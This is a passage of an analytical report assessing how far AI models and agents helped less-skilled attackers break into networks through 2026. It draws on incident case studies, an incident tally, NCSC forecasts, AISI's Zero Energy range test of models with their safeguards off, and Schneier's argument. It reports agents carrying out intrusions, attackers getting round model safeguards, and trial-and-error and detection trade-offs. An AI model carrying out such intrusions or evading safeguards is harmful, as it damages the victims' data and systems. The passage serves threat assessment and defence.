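| French-speaking operator (SOCRadar) | Low to moderate | Probably, for some tasks | Yes |
| 600 firewalls (AWS) | Low to medium | Some, mainly in writing software | Yes |
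| State-linked group (Anthropic) | High | No clear sign | Yes |

The 14-company case is the best evidence that a model took an attacker beyond his own skills. In the logs, Claude carries out most of the steps, and little suggests that the attacker could have done them himself. But nobody tested him without a model, and the right comparison is with someone who can still use public resources. Many of the weaknesses in these cases were already public. Anyone could download working attack code for the flaw that let BabidiGhost into the insurer, so a determined novice might have managed that break-in without a model, though probably not while attacking 50 other targets.

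BabidiGhost's takeover of 1,093 Metabase servers mainly shows that the agent could work at scale, since it could repeat the method on other servers once it had worked on one. The attack on the French local government body is better evidence of ability, because the agent had to get from one exposed system to control of all the accounts. But a moderately skilled person could have done this without a model, and SOCRadar's revised assessment makes it less certain that BabidiGhost lacked the skill to do so.

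The attacker Amazon described gained much more in volume than in ability. Trying common passwords takes little knowledge, and the model let the attacker do this in dozens of countries and sort the results. The attacker probably couldn't have written the custom software alone, but it didn't get them through a well-maintained network.

A case from April 2026 is an even clearer example of volume. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes a largely automated attack, found on another exposed server, that the attacker used Claude Code to help run. The system scanned millions of targets for one known flaw and confirmed more than 900 successes, fewer than one in a thousand. The attacker then sorted through the results to decide which victims to focus on. Scanning for a known flaw is an old technique, and this attacker evidently knew what to do with the access.

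Some earlier attackers also brought their own methods. In August 2025 Anthropic described an extortion operation in which the criminal had given Claude Code a file of preferred techniques to follow, though Claude still made some decisions itself, such as which data to take and how to word the demands.

On 30 November, SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026) reported that AI agents had broken into three payment companies and stolen details of 737,793 cards along with more than 4 million other records. This is the most costly recent case, but we can't classify it as evidence of a new ability without knowing whether the operator could have done it before.

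The three attackers with limited skills relied on known flaws, weak passwords and systems that should never have been open to the internet. Models' training data includes a great deal about all of these. The attackers could choose victims with familiar weaknesses, so they seldom tested the NCSC's doubt about models' reliability on niche topics. When Amazon's attacker did need something particular to one network, the model gave little help. An attacker who wants to break into one specific company can't avoid this problem by choosing another victim.

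### What the published cases leave out

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) tries to count all attacks involving AI, and lists 289 reported between January 2023 and 17 November 2026. Each entry is one operation that a model's provider, a security company, a government or the press has described, and in which someone has stated or credibly suspected that AI was used.

| Year | Reported attacks | AI reported to have done attack work | Share (%) |
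|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45 |

In the 92 attacks in the third column, AI ran on its own (25) or partly on its own (67). In the other 197, it assisted a person. The definition of an attack is broad. All five entries from 2023 involve faked voices or faces, and many later ones are scams of the same kind, so the total is a poor measure of how many people got technical help with breaking into a network.

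Each entry also has an evidence grade. In the 146 "confirmed" cases, the provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator has stated that the attacker used AI and has direct evidence, such as recovered prompts or the provider's records. In the 110 "strong" cases, a credible security company or agency has inferred the use of AI, for example from the style of the code. The script Huntress found with the leftover placeholder would seem to fit this grade. The 33 "suspected" cases rest on thin or second-hand evidence, such as an attacker's own boast.

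These grades rate only the evidence that the attacker used AI. A "confirmed" case may involve an expert who would have succeeded anyway, or a novice whose attack failed. The grade also depends partly on how careless the attacker was. An attacker who leaves a server full of prompts open to the internet provides enough evidence for a "confirmed" grade, but a careful attacker who used the same model in the same way might rate only "strong", or not appear at all.

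Most entries in the tally rest on a single account. It lists one independent publisher for 201 of the 289 attacks and two or more for 57. Its only source for the other 31 is an incident database. Sources name the model in 119 cases, fewer than half.

The count rose from 80 attacks in 2025 to 177 in less than eleven months of 2026, but part of the rise may be due to more reporting. Suppose there were actually 1,000 AI-assisted attacks in 2025 and investigators published 8 per cent of them, giving 80. If there were 1,475 attacks in 2026 and investigators published 12 per cent, the count would be 177. It would have more than doubled, although the real number of attacks rose by less than half. A higher publication rate is likely because interest in the subject has grown and agents leave fuller logs than chatbots did. However, the NCSC has also reported a marked rise in such attacks, so reporting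 is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

Reports in which AI did attack work rose from none in 2024 to 79 in 2026, so the shift towards agents is harder to dismiss. However, an attack that a model carried out is more newsworthy than one in which it only improved the attacker's spelling, and investigators may now be more willing to publish such cases.

An unusual number of the detailed cases come from exposed servers and forgotten logs. Trend Micro, for example, followed a campaign against governments and companies in Latin America from late 2025. It could describe the attacker's conversations with an agent because a badly configured server had exposed them. Cisco Talos studied logs that attackers had forgotten, and Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes hackers of all skill levels, not only beginners, in connection with that study.

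Careful attackers are therefore mostly missing from the record. People who achieved nothing are missing too, which makes the models look more useful than they are. Someone who asked a model for help, got a wrong answer and gave up left no victim and no stolen data for a researcher to find. The provider may have the conversation but has little reason to publish it. Amateurs who breached many companies also attract more attention than those who breached none. Even if wrong answers stopped nine out of ten novices, most published cases would be about the novices who succeeded.

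## Does the doubt still hold when models act and not only advise?

The 2023 warning was about a person who reads an answer and decides what to do with it, but several of those attackers used agents. If an agent invents a command, the computer rejects it, and the agent may find the right one a few seconds later, so the user may never learn of the mistake.

A model that can retry failed steps can be wrong quite often and still complete an attack. Suppose an attack has five steps and the model gets each one right 60 per cent of the time. A person who follows its advice once at each step will complete all five in about 8 per cent of cases (0.6⁵). An agent that has three tries at each step, with the same 60 per cent chance every time, will complete each step 93.6 per cent of the time (1 − 0.4³) and all five about 72 per cent of the time.

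A person can also ask the model again, as the attacker in the Huntress case seems to have done, but a novice may leave out the part of the error message that matters. The agent reads the whole message and can keep trying after repeated failures.

An agent can also learn unpublished facts by trial and error, because it can send requests to any device it can reach and see which ones the device accepts. Some of the agents in *PLCBench* got into unfamiliar controllers this way. For facts that can be learned from the target itself, trial and error weakens the NCSC's point about niche topics more than web search does.

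### Where trial and error fails

An agent needs some sign that something went wrong to notice a mistake, and some mistakes don't produce one. For example, an agent that copies an old version of a customer database by mistake gets no error message.

Misleading feedback can be worse than none, as it was when Erdem saw some Gemini runs end after a faulty first scan. Defenders can also mislead an agent deliberately with a honeypot, a decoy that responds much like a real server. The agent may then count a worthless break-in as a success.

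Other mistakes can't be undone. An agent that disables its target, as Claude did in Forescout's laboratory test, may not get a second try.

Finally, the defender may notice a failed attempt. The table extends the five-step example, using the earlier calculation's 13.5 per cent chance that a failed action gets the attacker stopped.

| Conditions | Chance of completing all five steps (%) |
|---|---|
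| One try at each step | 8 |
| Three tries at each step, every failure visible to the agent | 72 |
| The same, but one step gives no sign of failure or allows only one try | 46 |
| The same, but two steps are like that | 30 |
| Three tries at each step, every failure visible, 13.5% of failures get the attacker stopped | 53 |

Even in the last row, the agent does far better than the person who tries each step once, but it leaves more evidence. When nobody intervenes, a successful run in this example includes a little over two failed actions on average, while a person who succeeds with one try at each step has none. The agent can correct its mistakes, so the model's unreliability is less of an obstacle, but the failed actions make the attack easier to detect. The attacker therefore depends more on nobody watching when the model is wrong more often.

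### What the NCSC expected of less-skilled attackers

The NCSC's formal assessments use the probability scale that British government analysts share. "Unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35 per cent, a "realistic possibility" 40 to 50, "likely" 55 to 75, "highly likely" 80 to 90 and "almost certain" 95 or more.

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, covered the following two years. A table in it rated how much AI would help three groups of attackers, on a scale rising from "minimal uplift" to "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift".

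| Activity | Highly capable states | Capable states, firms that sell to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching a target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deceiving people, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift (from low base) |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift (from low base) |
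| Moving through a network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Copying data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The attacker in David C and Paul J's post was stuck inside a network. Ten months after the post, the NCSC forecast that AI would give novices no help moving through a network, and everyone else very little. That forecast held up fairly well over the two years it covered. Most people in the RAND trial failed the harder attack chains, and the attacker in Amazon's case, who asked a model for help moving through a network in early 2026, largely failed too.

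The NCSC's forecast for malware and exploits is harder to interpret. In its table, novices get more uplift than organised criminals, but the NCSC also wrote that any limited uplift in this area would "highly likely" be restricted to attackers who were already capable. Both could be true if novices got their tools from other people, and the NCSC thought it "almost certain" that capable groups would sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay. It also wrote that less-skilled attackers would "almost certainly" gain significantly in targeted phishing.

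A novice who improves "from low base" can improve a great deal and still be worse than an organised group. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that skilled criminals would focus on getting around models' safeguards so that they could offer AI tools as a service. This would uplift novices "from a low base" in opportunistic information gathering and disruption. The NCSC also judged that AI-enabled tools would "highly likely" give a wider range of attackers the ability to break into networks.

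In the same assessment, the NCSC called fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and expected that skilled people would have to stay involved. On its scale, "unlikely" means a chance of about one in three. The NCSC also warned that "technical surprise is likely".

The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (November 2026) extends the projections to 2028. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports a judgement by the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, that by 2028 attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. Telecompaper's *NCSC highlights growing threat of AI-enabled cyber attacks* reports another judgement, that AI will "highly likely" increase the efficiency and scale of attacks, including ransomware. In its annual review, the NCSC thought AI "unlikely" to fundamentally change attackers'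 goals.

These later judgements are about attackers in general, but they still matter for novices because the less-skilled attackers in the published cases mostly exploited known flaws in neglected systems. However, the NCSC still associated AI with expertise. The Record quotes the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying that AI in the hands of "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals" was making it more likely that attackers would find and exploit flaws at scale.

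### The rise since September 2026

In the NCSC blog post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026), Kris B, Ellen T and David Chismon described the agents that attackers were already using. They had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin reported. Organisations in several sectors were dealing with "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that connect a model to attack tools. Their developers had originally meant them for authorised security testing.

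The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses under attack were new. It also considered that the agents' tools "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to", which presumably means that a typical attacker could already get the same tools.

In the same post, though, the NCSC credited the frameworks with "an uplift in capability". Compared with people working without them, the frameworks were faster, searched more exhaustively, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run at scale. Cheap open models and illegal resellers of commercial ones helped keep costs down.

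The frameworks' activity was also noisy, and so easy to detect, because an exhaustive search that learns from its failures has to produce many of them. The NCSC's 2023 doubt that attackers would go undetected has therefore held up better than its doubt that the advice would work. But the NCSC warned that future versions of the frameworks might be built to be stealthier, and a company that has left a known flaw unfixed for years may not be reading its alerts either.

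### The hardest test so far

A week later, on 1 December, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes an attack by much stronger models on the hardest simulated network the institute had built. AISI tested the models with their safeguards against cyber misuse switched off.

Zero Energy is the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login details. AISI told it to gain administrative control of the research section and gave it no further guidance.

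The designers of AISI's earlier networks deliberately left a route for an attacker to find, but they left none in Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra still reached the goal in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished (an equipment fault ended the twelfth). GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, though AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

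These results are much better than those of the previous spring, when the best model completed a small, weakly defended network in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. Twelve successes in twelve attempts don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds, even on this network, because a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would succeed twelve times in a row about 5 per cent of the time. All the runs were on one network, so they provide little evidence about how the model would do on others.

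The models' methods are more relevant to the NCSC's doubt than their scores are. According to Zorz, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on knowledge of cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its networks before. The models also had no internet access, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes, so they couldn't look up missing information.

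Zero Energy was a niche topic in that nobody had planned a way through it, so nobody had written one down. But the network ran on Windows, about which there is a vast amount of public text. The result shows that a model can combine familiar knowledge in a new way and test the combination by experiment. It gives less reason to think that the same model would understand an obscure controller.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, cost 168 dollars and used 73.1 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted 42.6 hours and cost 429 dollars. The headlines mostly reported GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about 50 dollars. Some compared this time with the five months that AISI had spent building the network, although Thesis9 points out that building a test is a different job from passing it.

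### What the test left out

AISI described its earlier networks as having no defensive software, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy added automatic protection on its computers, but it still had no security team and no penalty for alerts. The lack of a team may have mattered a great deal, because a person who saw an alert in the second hour of a 15-hour run would have had plenty of time to respond. AISI therefore draws no conclusion about whether the models could avoid detection or stay in a live network.

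A mistake in the setup also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. This put them in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. The test is therefore weaker evidence about breaking into a company from outside, but closer to the NCSC's original example of an attacker who was already inside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

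Zorz lists several other limits. AISI had switched off one of Windows's security features because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest updates. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment. The lack of old equipment and careless users may have made the attack harder, since both give an attacker more ways in.

AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models might have done better with a larger budget or an expert to guide them. But AISI didn't measure how much the models help a human attacker. A novice might add nothing to what the model does alone, or might even make its results worse, as some novices in the biology study seem to have done.

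Most novices can't use the models as AISI tested them, either. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests took place from 10 to 13 November, before the model's release. According to Thesis9, OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards on high-risk security work and restricted a more permissive version to approved users.

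The NCSC responded on the same day with Peter Haigh's post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes its main judgements. The NCSC considered it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British companies' networks, especially those that don't meet its basic security standards. It cautioned against reading the results as proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organisation today", and said the attacks would probably be detectable.

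"Possible – perhaps likely" is looser than the fixed phrases of the formal assessments and sounds unsure, but it is far from "no uplift". The result also casts some doubt on the May 2025 forecast about full automation, because the models worked from start to finish without human help, although in a simulation and with a head start.

The NCSC considers it "likely" that open models with comparable abilities will arrive in 2027. It bases this estimate on AISI's finding that open-weight models are four to six months behind the best models. But when AISI measured that gap earlier in 2026, it warned that the result didn't predict whether open models would match the most recent jumps in ability.

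### Schneier on skill and ability

In July 2026, before any of these results, the security expert Bruce Schneier argued that AI was separating skill (what a person knows how to do) from ability (what they can get done). *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier, 2026) traces this separation back to well before language models. In 1998, members of the hacker group L0pht told the US Senate that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Some of that was bravado, but such attacks did require skill. "Script kiddies" then learned to run programs that skilled people had written, and the number of possible attackers grew.

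Schneier thinks AI is widening this gap quickly, because models can now attack a network with little detailed direction. He accepts that they all "do better in the hands of skilled attackers", but claims that a person with very little skill can now do serious damage. The published cases support this claim, at least for badly defended targets.

He also worries that people who gain the ability without the long training won't learn the moral code that the training instils. He thinks this code is why murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare. A reader of his blog offered a different explanation, that long training also puts off or filters out people who mean harm. Under either explanation, removing the need for training would remove a barrier to harm.

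The comparison with medicine is the weaker part of the argument. People don't need a professional qualification before they learn to break into computers, and ransomware groups have plenty of skilled members who aren't bound by a professional code. The training barrier in computer crime was probably always more about time and effort than about morals.

Schneier overstates the case, at least for difficult attacks, when he also writes that smaller open models, especially when several work together, are just as good as the leading companies' models. AISI still measures a gap of several months, and on Zero Energy, a few months separated a model that failed every time from models that always succeeded. But his conclusion that safeguards on commercial models can only delay attackers still holds as long as open models keep improving, even if they remain behind.

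### Tools that anyone can get

Schneier's argument that AI is giving attackers new abilities seems to conflict with the NCSC's remark that the agents' tools offer "no new capability".

The conflict mostly disappears if we distinguish having the tools from being able to use them. Suppose that 1,000 people have downloaded the same free attack tools, but only 50 know how to use them. An agent that can operate the tools then lets another 400 use them successfully. The tools can't do anything new, and they don't open any network that was closed to the original 50, but the number of people who can break in has risen from 50 to 450.

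The NCSC's remark describes the tools, while Schneier's argument describes the people who use them. The NCSC was also writing about the "typical threat actor", who presumably has some experience, and its phrase "an uplift in capability" shows that it thought the agents made some difference. The phrase "no new capability" could mislead a reader if quoted alone, in the same way as the "low" risk of 2023.

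If agents exploit only familiar weaknesses, fixing those weaknesses protects a company from both skilled and unskilled attackers. According to Martin, the NCSC believes that doing so would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Another of Schneier's readers concluded that the number of script kiddies doesn't matter, because defences that keep one out will keep them all out.

That is true of a flaw the company has already fixed, but less true of mistakes that come and go. Suppose a company accidentally exposes a password, and each attacker has a 1 per cent chance of finding it before the company notices. With 10 attackers, the chance that at least one finds it is about 10 per cent. With 200, it is 87 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). The extra attackers need no more skill than the first ten. The NCSC similarly warns that agents can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed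 for years.

Zero Energy is harder to reconcile with "no new capability", because the models made some of their own tools and found a route that skilled designers hadn't intended. But that remark described criminals using existing frameworks, often with cheap models, while AISI tested two of the strongest models available. The remark and AISI's result can both be accurate for late 2026. If open models catch up as the NCSC expects, the remark may not be true of attacks in 2027.

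Skilled people may keep an advantage even when models act. A guest commentary published by RUSI, a defence think tank, argues that once attackers and defenders have comparable tools, the advantage will come from whatever hasn't yet been automated, such as niche skills and operations against physical equipment. Part of the NCSC's original doubt would then still hold, though for fewer subjects as agents improve.
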